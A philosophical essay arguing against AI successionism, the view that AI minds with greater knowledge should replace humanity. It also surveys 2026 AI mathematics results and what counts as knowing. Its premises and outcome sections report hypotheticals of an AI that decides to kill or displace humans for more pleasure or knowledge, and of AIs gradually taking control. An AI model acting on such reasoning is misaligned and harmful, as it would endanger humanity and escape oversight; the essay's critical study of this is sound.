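# Could an AI's greater capacity for knowledge outweigh human survival?

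## The argument that a better knower should replace humanity

AI successionism is the view that artificial minds should replace humanity as the leading intelligence, even if humanity ends as a result. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis wrote in 2005 about people who would accept that outcome to build godlike machines, and the idea now has a following inside the industry. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on the idea of a "worthy successor". Ten years earlier, the Google co-founder Larry Page had accused Elon Musk of speciesism, or favouring humans merely because of their species, when Musk opposed the idea of AI replacing humanity.

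Successionists disagree about what would justify machines replacing humanity. Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, cares about consciousness and how far AI could spread it. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind a movement for building AI as fast as possible, trusts in what he sees as the universe's tendency toward intelligence. The philosopher Derek Shiller bases his argument on how good the lives of artificial beings could be. Another version of the view holds that knowing is the most valuable thing a mind can do, that machines will know far more than people can, and that people should therefore give way. The successor is the artificial mind, or population of minds, that would take humanity's place. Replacement means that the successor arrives and humanity ends, whether by force or by dying out peacefully.

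The thought has some pull even on its opponents. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025), which goes on to argue against surrender, grants that once AI does nearly everything better than people, standing in its way can look like parochial selfishness. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Knowledge has intrinsic value: it is good for its own sake, apart from what it leads to.
2. Advanced AI can have far more knowledge than humans can.
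3. More of what is intrinsically valuable is better, whoever has it.
4. Whatever else humanity adds to the world is worth less than the knowledge the world would gain by replacing it.
5. Humanity's survival and the greatest knowledge conflict, so the world cannot have both.

Therefore humanity should give way to the successor.

Many people accept the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports that hedonists think only pleasure is good for its own sake, but that most philosophers who have written on the question disagree. Premise 2 has become hard to reject. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that AI could soon outdo the best humans in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also reports that Wang rejected any "handover" of society to AI in the post, so a person can accept premise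 2 and still reject the conclusion.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3, which is easy to overlook. This premise makes value impersonal, so a theorem counts for as much in a machine's mind as in a human one. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) presents a theory of this type. It identifies the good with creating a certain kind of information, and it concludes that machines able to create that information could go on producing good after humans had died out.

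Premises 4 and 5 are about quantities, and a little notation helps. Let K₁ be the value of the knowledge in a world with the successor alone. Let K₂ be the value of the knowledge in a world where humans live on beside it, and H the value of everything else humanity adds. Replacement gives the better world only if

K₁ − K₂ > H.

The extra knowledge that comes from humanity's absence has to exceed H, and this extra may be far less than the successor's total. Suppose humans keep a thousandth of the available energy and matter, and knowledge grows in proportion to the resources the successor has. Then K₂ is 99.9 per cent of K₁, and removing humanity adds only the last tenth of a per cent. An advocate can correctly reply that a tenth of a per cent of something immense is still immense, but this reply assumes that enough knowledge could outweigh H at all. There are at least three reasons to doubt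 that assumption, all set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some goods may be "higher" than others, so that any amount of the higher good outweighs any amount of the lower. Some goods may share no common scale. And the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore, for example, thought that the awareness of a beautiful object has great value, though neither awareness alone nor the unseen object has much.

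In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks imagines a powerful AI that sincerely wants as much pleasure in the world as possible. It might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and that AIs would turn the same resources into more pleasure. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants as much knowledge as possible, so its goal could conflict with human survival.

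The five premises also don't establish that humanity should give way. They show at most that a world with the successor and without humanity would be better. The conclusion requires a further, consequentialist principle that the right act is whichever has the best consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill people whatever the gain can accept every premise and still refuse to replace humanity by force.

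### Two claims that travel together

The claim that an AI's value lies in its capacity for knowledge is separate from the claim that this value outweighs human survival, though people often make the two together.

An observatory is valuable for what astronomers learn from it. Suppose a new design would let them learn a thousand times more than all earlier telescopes combined, but the only good site is a mountaintop with a village on it, and the builders can have the site only if the villagers die. Everyone involved could agree that the observatory would be very valuable, and why, and still refuse to build it. To decide in favor of building, they would need to know what the villagers' lives are worth and whether anyone may trade them away, and facts about telescopes can't settle either question.

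A successionist may object that an observatory is only a tool, whereas a successor would be a knower in its own right. Panickssery's example in *Why I am not a successionist* avoids this objection because the replacements are also minds. Panickssery would not kill or sterilise family members so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, even though these people would be better by standards that Panickssery shares. The essay attributes this refusal to a biologically hardwired preference for one's own kind, and successionists will answer that this preference is the bias they object to. But the example doesn't depend on that explanation, because a person can admit that the strangers would be cleverer and kinder and still see no reason to make the swap.

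### The terms

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake. Helping someone in need may be good because it meets the need, and meeting the need may be good because it brings relief, but these explanations eventually end at something that is good for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. Knowing how a virus spreads has instrumental value, since doctors can use it to save lives, but under premise 1 it would be good even if it saved nobody. The philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of intrinsic goods includes truth, knowledge and understanding, but also life, pleasure, beauty, love, friendship, achievement, freedom, peace and adventure. Anyone who accepts the whole list has many goods besides knowledge to weigh under premise 4, though a successor might supply some of those as well.

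Some philosophers think the traditional term "intrinsic goodness" covers two ideas that need separate names. Christine Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper that first appeared in 1983, separates intrinsic goodness, which a thing has from its own nature, from final goodness, which it has as an end. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), set out the claim that some final values are not intrinsic. A standard example is the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which people may value for its own sake because of its history rather than its own nature. Many writers still use "intrinsic" for everything that is good for its own sake, as do the five premises.

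The distinction still matters to premise 3. If knowledge is valuable because of its own nature, it's natural to think it has the same value in any mind. But if some of its value comes from relations, such as who discovered it and what it meant to them, then the claim that its value is the same "whoever has it" needs an argument.

Knowledge, on the traditional analysis, is justified true belief, and it can come in isolated pieces. A person who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why. Understanding is grasping why something is true and how it connects with other truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that it is typically harder to get than knowledge. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) argues that having the right explanation isn't enough, because one must also grasp it, and grasping a property means being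 able to recognise instances of it. A student who has copied out a correct proof may lack that ability, though it seems a machine could have it. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding has a special value that knowledge lacks, in that it is worth more than any of its parts. If Kvanvig is right, premise 2 has to be true of understanding, and an enormous store of correct answers would not make it so.

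A creature is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that creature. Jones compares a cat with a rock to show why consciousness matters ethically. Things matter to the cat because it feels pain, while nothing matters to the rock. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *New Paper in Draft*, describe the continuing dispute over whether a computer could be conscious. Biologicists think the biological details are crucial, while functionalists think the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. Faggella's case for a successor fails if the machines feel nothing. The case from knowledge might still hold, provided a mind without experience can know things and its knowing them is worth something.

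Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls objective list theories, several things benefit a person, and *The Elements of Well-Being* gives knowledge of important matters as one of them. But being good for the knower is different from being good, full stop. A villain's health is good for the villain, yet one may doubt that it makes the world better. The replacement argument requires knowledge to be good, full stop. If knowledge is good only as a part of welfare, the successor's discoveries have value only if the successor has a life that can go well or badly for it.

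Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests and claims count morally for its own sake. A thing can be valuable without having moral status. *Moral Status* argues that paintings and cars have none because they have no interests that anyone could promote or set back. An AI that knew everything but wanted and felt nothing might be like a painting, valuable but with no claim on anybody. Humans do have moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes in terms of reasons and requirements about how to treat a being. A requirement not to kill someone isn't obviously an amount of value that enough knowledge could exceed.

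### Four outcomes

"AI takes over from us" can mean that someone or something kills humanity, that humans die out peacefully, that they merge with machines, or that they live on beside an AI that knows more than they do. Only the first two are clearly cases of replacement.

An argument for killing humanity has to justify the deaths of more than eight billion people, most of whom want to live. Hendrycks describes an AI that maximises pleasure and would think it had such a justification. Hendrycks contrasts it with an AI that follows Kant's ethics, which could not kill or lie to people but might care little whether their lives went well.

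If humans die out peacefully because a last generation has no children, nobody dies early and the objection to killing does not apply. David Benatar, the philosopher who argues that it is better never to come into existence, thinks it would be good for humanity to end this way but condemns ending it by killing. So even a sound argument for dying out would not support killing. Peaceful extinction is also harder for defenders of humanity to object to, because they cannot point to victims and must explain why it would be bad for there to be no more people.

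Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to recommend merging with AI. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, published in The Nation, recalls that he wrote in 2017 that humans could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away or work out how to merge with it. The most extreme form of merging would be uploading, in which a person's mind runs as software. The article argues that uploaded people, who would have no bodies and could share memories at will, would be different enough from biological humans to count as a new species. Whether humanity would then have survived depends on what "humanity" means, and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many different ways. Sauchelli goes further and suggests that if some AIs could count as some of "us", a future in which only superintelligent AIs survive might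 not always be our extinction. These views don't support the five-premise argument, because people who hope to merge expect humans to become the great knowers themselves, which contradicts premise 5.

Most of the current debate is about whether humans or AIs will make the decisions, and people on both sides expect humans to survive. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes in *The Silent Consensus* how AIs could end up in charge without anybody choosing it. If a company's AI systems do research, negotiate, invest and manufacture better than people can, human managers only slow it down, so its owners have every reason to stop interfering. If the same thing happens across the economy, humans lose their primacy. Ball thinks they might then live very well off the machines' work or might become steadily less relevant. Critics call deliberately handing control to AI "handoverism". Zvi Mowshowitz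 opposes it in *Being Against Handoverism*, but the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

The strongest case for handing power to AIs would let humanity survive. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should take most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous than people as well as cleverer and faster, and compares this to voters handing power to representatives. It even proposes that humans keep the resources nearby while AIs use distant regions of space to create as much value as they can. Similarly, a commenter on *Alignment and succession* would be delighted to see a far better forest exist somewhere, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth. If the successor can have nearly all of space without touching the Earth, the only knowledge lost by letting humanity survive is what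 the successor would have learned with one small planet's worth of matter and sunlight.

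## Ross's two universes and whether knowledge is good in itself

Philosophers have argued since Plato about premise 1, that knowledge is good for its own sake. Heathwood's *Monism and Pluralism about Value* opens with the example of Plato's *Philebus*, in which Philebus holds that pleasure is the good and Socrates replies that knowledge is. A pluralist can hold that both are good in themselves. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) was a pluralist who defended the value of knowledge with a thought experiment about two universes.

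In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) asks the reader to imagine two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, where pleasure is matched to virtue equally well. People in one understand the nature and laws of their universe far better than people in the other. Ross thinks nobody could doubt that the universe with more understanding is better.

A universe with more knowledge would normally have better medicine and less pain. Ross removes this advantage by stipulating that both universes contain equal pleasure and virtue. If doctors in the better-informed universe cure more diseases, something else there must go worse to keep the total pleasure equal. Only its greater understanding could then make that universe better, so anyone who shares Ross's judgement that it is better has to reject hedonism.

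Ross's thought experiment doesn't show how much knowledge is worth. Let P be the pleasure in a universe (assumed to be above zero), K its knowledge and V its total value, with virtue fixed. Ross judges that V goes up when K goes up and P stays the same. This is true if V = P + 1000K, where one unit of knowledge makes up for the loss of a thousand units of pleasure. It is also true if V = P + K/1000, where a unit of knowledge makes up for the loss of only a thousandth of a unit of pleasure, and if V = P × (1 + K), where knowledge makes pleasure more valuable but would add nothing to a universe without pleasure. Knowledge could even be a tie-breaker, which matters only when everything else is equal. The replacement argument needs knowledge to be worth a great deal compared with everything humanity adds, and Ross's universes give no reason to think it is. Both universes also contain people,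 and nobody in either has died so that somebody else could know more.

Ross does agree with part of premise 3. He writes that a virtuous disposition or a given piece of knowledge is equally good whether it is his own or another person's. He also thinks we have a duty to bring about as much good as we can. But this duty is only "prima facie", meaning that it counts in favour of an act but other duties can outweigh it.

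### Virtue above knowledge

In the chapter with the two universes, Ross concludes that virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous are good in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he ranks virtue first, then knowledge, with pleasure last. By virtue he means good motives and the actions that come from them. He considers the desire to do one's duty the best motive. He calls virtue "infinitely" better than knowledge, if knowledge means only a condition of the intellect.

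The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross* explains that, for Ross, a piece of knowledge is better than a pleasure only if it partly fulfils a desire for knowledge. This desire is virtuous, and it makes the knowledge better than the pleasure. On this view, if a machine stored every truth without wanting to know anything, its knowledge would not be better than pleasure.

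Ross's later book, *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939), is more useful to someone arguing for an AI successor. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, reports that Ross now places intellectual and artistic activities alongside virtue, always above the other goods. No amount of human pleasure could then outweigh them. The same does not hold for human virtue, which Ross still counts among the highest goods.

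Under Ross's 1930 ranking, no discovery could be big enough to make up for the virtue a person gives up by knowingly doing wrong to gain knowledge. This would apply, for example, to a doctor who infects patients without their consent to learn how a disease spreads, knowing that this is wrong.

A sincere fanatic is a harder case, because someone who truly believed that duty required killing humanity for the sake of knowledge might act from the very motive Ross ranks highest. Ross would still condemn the killing, because he thinks the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to do good. He says we don't generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. But in *The Foundations of Ethics* he allows harm when the good very substantially outweighs the evil, and a successionist will say that the successor's knowledge is such a good.

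To use this exception, the successionist has to compare a quantity of knowledge with the lives of everyone on Earth. Ross doubts that anyone has a method even for much simpler comparisons. He says that when his opponents have to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure, they can only rely on an opinion "for which no logical basis can be offered". He admits the same of his own judgements about conflicting duties. The end of humanity would also end human virtue, and knowledge alone could never make up for that loss. The successor would have to be virtuous as well as knowledgeable, so its advocate could no longer argue from knowledge alone.

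Many philosophers find this ranking too rigid. Skelton mainly objects to Ross's claim that any amount of virtue outweighs any amount of pleasure or relief from pain. Ross argues that virtue must be infinitely superior because we often feel a duty to become better people but hardly ever feel a duty to get pleasure for ourselves. Skelton answers that Ross himself decides, earlier in the same book, that we do have a duty to promote our own pleasure. Even if we had no such duty, it wouldn't follow that virtue is infinitely superior. Skelton thinks a small loss of virtue is sometimes worth accepting to prevent a lot of pain.

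This criticism seems right, and it presumably applies to knowledge too. A historian who tells a small lie to get into a closed archive, and solves an important problem there, may have made the world better overall. If so, knowledge can sometimes outweigh a wrong. But the death of everyone is far worse than a small lie, and the successionist would need a separate argument for each increase in harm.

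The value of knowledge can itself limit the pursuit of knowledge. Hurka (2014) describes a view on which we have separate and stronger duties not to destroy goods such as knowledge and virtue. Someone who held this view and cared only about knowledge would still have a strong reason not to kill people, because killing them would destroy what they know.

### Moore on knowledge by itself

By contrast, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had concluded in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that knowledge has little or no value by itself, although it is an essential part of the greatest goods and adds enormously to their value. He thought the greatest goods were the enjoyment of beautiful things and affection between people.

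Moore reached these judgements by the method of isolation. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, we imagine that it exists completely alone and ask whether it is good that it exists. Moore applied the method to beauty by imagining two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. By the last chapter of the book, though, he considered the value of unseen beauty negligible.

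Plato had used a similar test. In the *Philebus*, Socrates asks whether anyone would choose a life of complete knowledge with no pleasure or pain, and Protarchus agrees that nobody would. They also agree that nobody would choose a life of pleasure without thought, and conclude that the best life is a mixture of knowledge and pleasure.

The method's weakness is that it ends in a bare judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* describes Moore's belief that we recognise truths about intrinsic goodness by direct insight, and that trying to derive them from anything else is a sign of "confusion". If one person considers knowledge in isolation and judges it a great good, and another finds no value in it, Moore has no further argument for either of them.

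His other main idea is that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, which Hurka (2019) calls the principle of organic unities in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*. Moore imagines a man who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people. He believes they are real, but none of them exist. Moore thinks a universe containing only this man is much worse than one in which the scenery and the friends exist as he believes they do. To illustrate with invented numbers, a true belief alone might be worth 0 and the enjoyment alone 1, while the two together are worth 10.

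Ross and Moore could both be right, because their cases differ. Ross adds knowledge to universes that already have happy and virtuous people in them, while Moore takes away everything except knowledge. Suppose value follows the formula V = P × (1 + K), where P is enjoyment and K is knowledge. More knowledge then improves both of Ross's universes but has no value where nobody enjoys anything. A successionist who cites Ross therefore can't assume that the value would survive if only the knowledge did.

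Several more recent philosophers have built theories of what makes a life go well on Moore's principle. Hurka names Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan as defenders of "hybrid" theories, on which a person's good is a whole that combines pleasure and knowledge, and neither is enough on its own. On such a theory, a successor that knew everything but didn't enjoy anything would have no good of its own.

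### How much does a mind know?

According to premise 2, advanced AI can have far more knowledge than humans, and according to premise 3, more knowledge is better. Both premises require a way to tell how much a mind knows.

Knowledge is hard to measure by counting truths, because it isn't clear what counts as one truth. Someone who finds that a jar contains 5,000 grains of sand also knows that it contains more than 4,999, more than 4,998, and so on down to zero, which makes 5,000 extra truths for no extra work. Even with a rule against this sort of double counting, a pile of 1.5 million grains would supply over a trillion truths, one for the distance between each pair of grains. Hardly anyone would think that a person who learned all these distances knew more than Darwin did, in any sense worth caring about.

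Philosophers call this the problem of trivial truths. Treanor (2020), in *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error*, agrees that we can know more or less, but traces the problem to a mistaken view of what knowing more consists in. If it isn't a matter of knowing a greater number of truths, the person who measured the sand may not know more than Darwin.

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka is a leading writer on perfectionism, the view that excellences such as knowledge and achievement are good whether or not anyone enjoys them. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (1993) includes knowledge, achievement and deep personal relations among the objective human goods. In a later lecture at Oxford, Hurka (2024) assumes that the value of someone's knowledge depends on both how many items they know and how significant each one is.

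According to Joseph Moore's (2024) summary of the lectures, Hurka measures significance by generality alone, which comes in two kinds. Knowledge has intrinsic generality when it is about many objects in many times and places, as a law of physics is. It has relative generality when the knower uses it to explain many other truths. Hurka suggests that relative generality may matter more. The subject matter makes no difference, so knowing about good things is no better than knowing about bad ones.

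Suppose a table lists how far a million dropped stones had fallen after various times. Alice memorises the entries as unrelated facts. Beth also knows every entry, but she knows the law that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, and she uses it to explain each one. Each entry is worth one point, and the law is worth one point plus another for each entry Beth explains with it. These points are invented, but they follow Hurka's idea. Alice has 1,000,000 points. Beth has 1,000,000 for the entries and 1,000,001 for the law, about twice Alice's total, although she knows only one more thing.

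Now suppose Beth knows the law but has worked out only ten entries. She gets ten points for those and eleven for the law, while Alice has a million. To put Beth ahead again, we could give the law a very large value for its intrinsic generality, since it is true of countless stones that nobody has dropped yet, or we could make each entry worth almost nothing. But if values simply add up, enough trivial facts will still outweigh the law. The only ways to prevent this are to give trivial facts no value or to deny that values simply add up.

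The choice affects the replacement argument, which depends on K₁ − K₂, the extra value of a successor's knowledge if humans were gone. A successor that left humans a thousandth of the available resources would very probably find the same general laws as one that took everything. Most of what it missed would be particular facts, which are worth the least if explanation is what matters. Hurka also gives credit for using a law to explain more facts, but an advocate who relied on this would be asking humanity to die so that the successor could apply laws it already understood to a few more cases. Hurka's view further weakens the advocate's case by adding up knowledge across everyone who has it, so the modest knowledge of many people may be worth more than the deep knowledge of a few.

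### Knowledge, true belief and understanding

Ross's universes differ in understanding, which is more than having correct beliefs. Philosophers who study knowledge have long debated what that difference is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the debate to Plato's *Meno*. There, Socrates points out that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way, which raises the question of why knowledge is better than correct opinion.

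Ross answered that even correct opinion always rests partly on things like wishes, hopes and fears, whereas knowledge is certain and grasps the facts directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Ross gives a good counterexample. Someone who concludes from the best polling data that a candidate will probably win may be right without certainty or wishful thinking. Hurka instead appeals to organic unities. As Joseph Moore reports his view, a person knows something when the fact that makes their belief true also explains why the belief is justified. When truth and justification are connected in this way, they may be worth more together than separately.

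Alan Millar, in the first half of Millar and Kvanvig's *The Value of Knowledge* (2011), argues that inquiry by its nature aims at knowledge. In his view, someone who wants to find out whether something is true hasn't fully succeeded until they know the answer and how they know it. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, notes that several scholars think *episteme*, the Greek word behind "epistemology", is closer to "understanding" than to "knowledge". On their reading, the intellectual good the Greeks sought was the ability to see how the parts of the world are systematically related.

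These accounts help explain why an AI with only a list of correct answers would lack something, but they give less support to premise 1. Millar's argument is about what completes an inquiry, and a person who counts the grains of sand in a jar can complete one. Knowing the number is a better result for that inquiry than guessing it correctly, just as checkmate is a better result in chess than a draw. It doesn't follow that the world is better for containing either result.

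### The unread library and the unconscious reader

Suppose a universe contains nothing except a library. Its books state every truth and explanation, but nobody will ever read them. Ross classes knowledge as a state of mind, so on his view this universe contains no knowledge, only books that could have given knowledge to a reader. A second universe has the same library, but its books are blank. If the first universe seems better, this may be because it is hard to picture books without picturing someone who might open them. Once it is certain that nobody will, the printed books seem to have no more value than the blank ones.

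The library could contain a machine that has no experiences but reads all the books, answers any question about them correctly and uses their laws to explain events it has never encountered. Hurka's definition of knowledge doesn't mention experience. If the machine has beliefs, it could satisfy the definition better than any human, and its knowledge would be as general as knowledge can be. This is probably the strongest argument for valuing a knower that feels nothing, and it would apply to an AI that finds a proof no person ever reads.

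A defender of the machine can also use sleep as an example. A mathematician in dreamless sleep still knows her theorems, and it would be odd if her knowledge lost its value every night and regained it every morning. If knowledge can be valuable for eight hours without any experience, the defender can ask why it could not be valuable without experience forever.

But suppose the mathematician never wakes up. Doctors keep her body alive for a thousand years, and her brain preserves every theorem. It is hard to believe that those thousand years contain a great good, or that the universe would be much worse if her memories faded in the first week. Her knowledge seems valuable on an ordinary night because she will wake up and think with it. Unlike her, the machine is using what it knows. But in a universe without experience, this activity helps nobody, so it can't add value by being useful. The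 defender has to say that explaining things is good even when nobody is aware of the explanation or benefits from it.

Some people will accept this, but Ross's comparison doesn't support them, because both of his universes contain people. A proper test would compare two universes without experience, one with a machine that understands everything and one with a machine that understands nothing. Ross thought his own comparison left no room for doubt, but very few people would say that about this one. Premise 1 is therefore much less secure for an unconscious successor than for a conscious one.

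Hedonists go further and say that knowledge matters only through its effects on experience. People enjoy satisfying their curiosity, and they suffer less when doctors know more. On this account, Ross's readers prefer the universe with more understanding because knowledge has nearly always come with such benefits in their own lives, and they keep associating the two even when Ross tells them that the pleasures are equal. This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't prove the judgement wrong. Skelton points out that even the hedonist Henry Sidgwick accepted that cultivated people regard knowledge and art as ends apart from the pleasure these bring.

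A hedonist can also make some room for knowledge. In *Pleasure and the Good Life*, Fred Feldman distinguishes sensory pleasure, such as the warmth of a bath, from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. He considers a version of hedonism in which attitudinal pleasure is worth more when what the person is pleased about is true. This could explain why Moore's deceived man is worse off than someone with real friends, without giving true belief any value of its own. If a view like this is right, a machine that feels nothing could discover every law of nature without making the world better, unless somebody was still there to enjoy or use what it found.

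## The AI mathematics of 2026 and what counts as knowing

The replacement argument also depends on premise 2, that advanced AI can have far more knowledge than humans can. The best evidence for it comes from mathematics, where AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in the second half of 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and reports solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, most of them without much effort, and roughly one in eleven led to a publishable result. Most of the results came from a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi (2026), and the average solution took about three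 hours of computing.

Some of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 problems, about a third, had such code on the day of release. Four days later Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, the day after it published them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), citing Retraction Watch, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that broke one argument and a construction that two further manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects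 most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the unchecked ones.

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and hasn't published a list of its failures, so its own numbers are a poor guide to how much of mathematics AI can do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, a measure no company controls, and counts how many have been solved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. How often a problem is mentioned isn't quite the same as how deep it is, but a jump this large doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

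AI seems to do more in mathematics than find counterexamples, which can refute a general claim without explaining anything. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results. Among the top 300 problems on djbinder's list, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics, is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. It implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x. OpenAI's October release had already included a proof of a weaker limit, roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, the limit on the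 error is 10¹⁴ from the October result and 10⁸ from the November result.

### Finding, checking, possessing and understanding

People who say that an AI "knows" some piece of mathematics may mean that it found the answer or the proof, that it checked it, that it possesses it as a lasting belief it can recall and use, or that it understands it. A human mathematician who proves a theorem usually does all four, so there was little reason to distinguish them before the Riemann proof.

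Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces much of the announcement, which credits Alpöge with the general approach and with a simplified "toy" problem to imitate. Claude then supplied many of the crucial steps, including the right length for a long chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

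The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for either of them to check by reading, so Lean's checker did it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof within a day.

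Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the one people care about. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, therefore asks about any proof in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Riemann proof passes on all four, partly because it uses a one-line definition that Alpöge didn't write and that was already in Lean's shared library.

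Other projects have had trouble with the first question. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions by 30 November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some of these are valid proofs of statements that somebody had translated wrongly into Lean. The checker confirmed these proofs, but they don't solve the original problems.

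Checking proofs is valuable because it protects people from error. It would be strange to say that Lean's kernel knows anything about prime numbers, since it tests proofs about primes and knots in the same way.

It is harder to say who possesses the Riemann result. Almost all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and the proof made them certain of it. But running a language model like Claude doesn't change its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned in training. A new session with Claude therefore starts with no more of the proof than before, unless Anthropic trains a later model on it or gives the model the file containing it. Until then, the proof persists only in that file, like the books in the unread library of the previous section. A successor with lasting memory wouldn't have this limitation, but a current AI that has discovered something doesn't necessarily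 know it afterwards.

Human understanding of the proof lagged behind the proof itself. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was all but certain that the proof was correct, but it did not give him the explanation he had hoped for: "We really wanted to know why it was true." The Chicago number theorist Frank Calegari welcomed the proof in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on his blog Persiflage (2026), but he still tells students that understanding is the goal.

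### Does the AI understand its proofs?

These mathematicians are complaining that people don't understand the proof. But Premise 2 is about the machine, so a successor that understood everything would satisfy it even if no human could follow anything it said.

Calegari defends Alpöge with the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, from which Alpöge took the volume with the proof. Claude could not have found the proof by trying one string of symbols after another until Lean accepted one, a method that would have required no understanding. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of just 1,000 characters, and no computer could get through a noticeable fraction of them. A system that finds long proofs in a few hours has to avoid nearly all the hopeless routes without trying them, which takes some ability to tell what is relevant to what.

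Some of the October results seem to show more than a good sense of direction. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that have almost nothing in common. Recognising that a construction fits two unfamiliar problems is at least close to grasping the construction in Strevens's sense. Sauer's case is not unusual, since GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reports that many of the solutions joined distant branches of mathematics, using more knowledge than any one person has.

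There is also evidence on the other side. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI released a paper and Lean code. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says the model may have come up with two different proofs. The mismatch is a reason to ask more questions before crediting the model with understanding.

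Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, finds that the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026) reports her explanation that companies train models to find answers but not to help people understand them. Many good mathematicians also explain their work badly, so poor exposition is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding.

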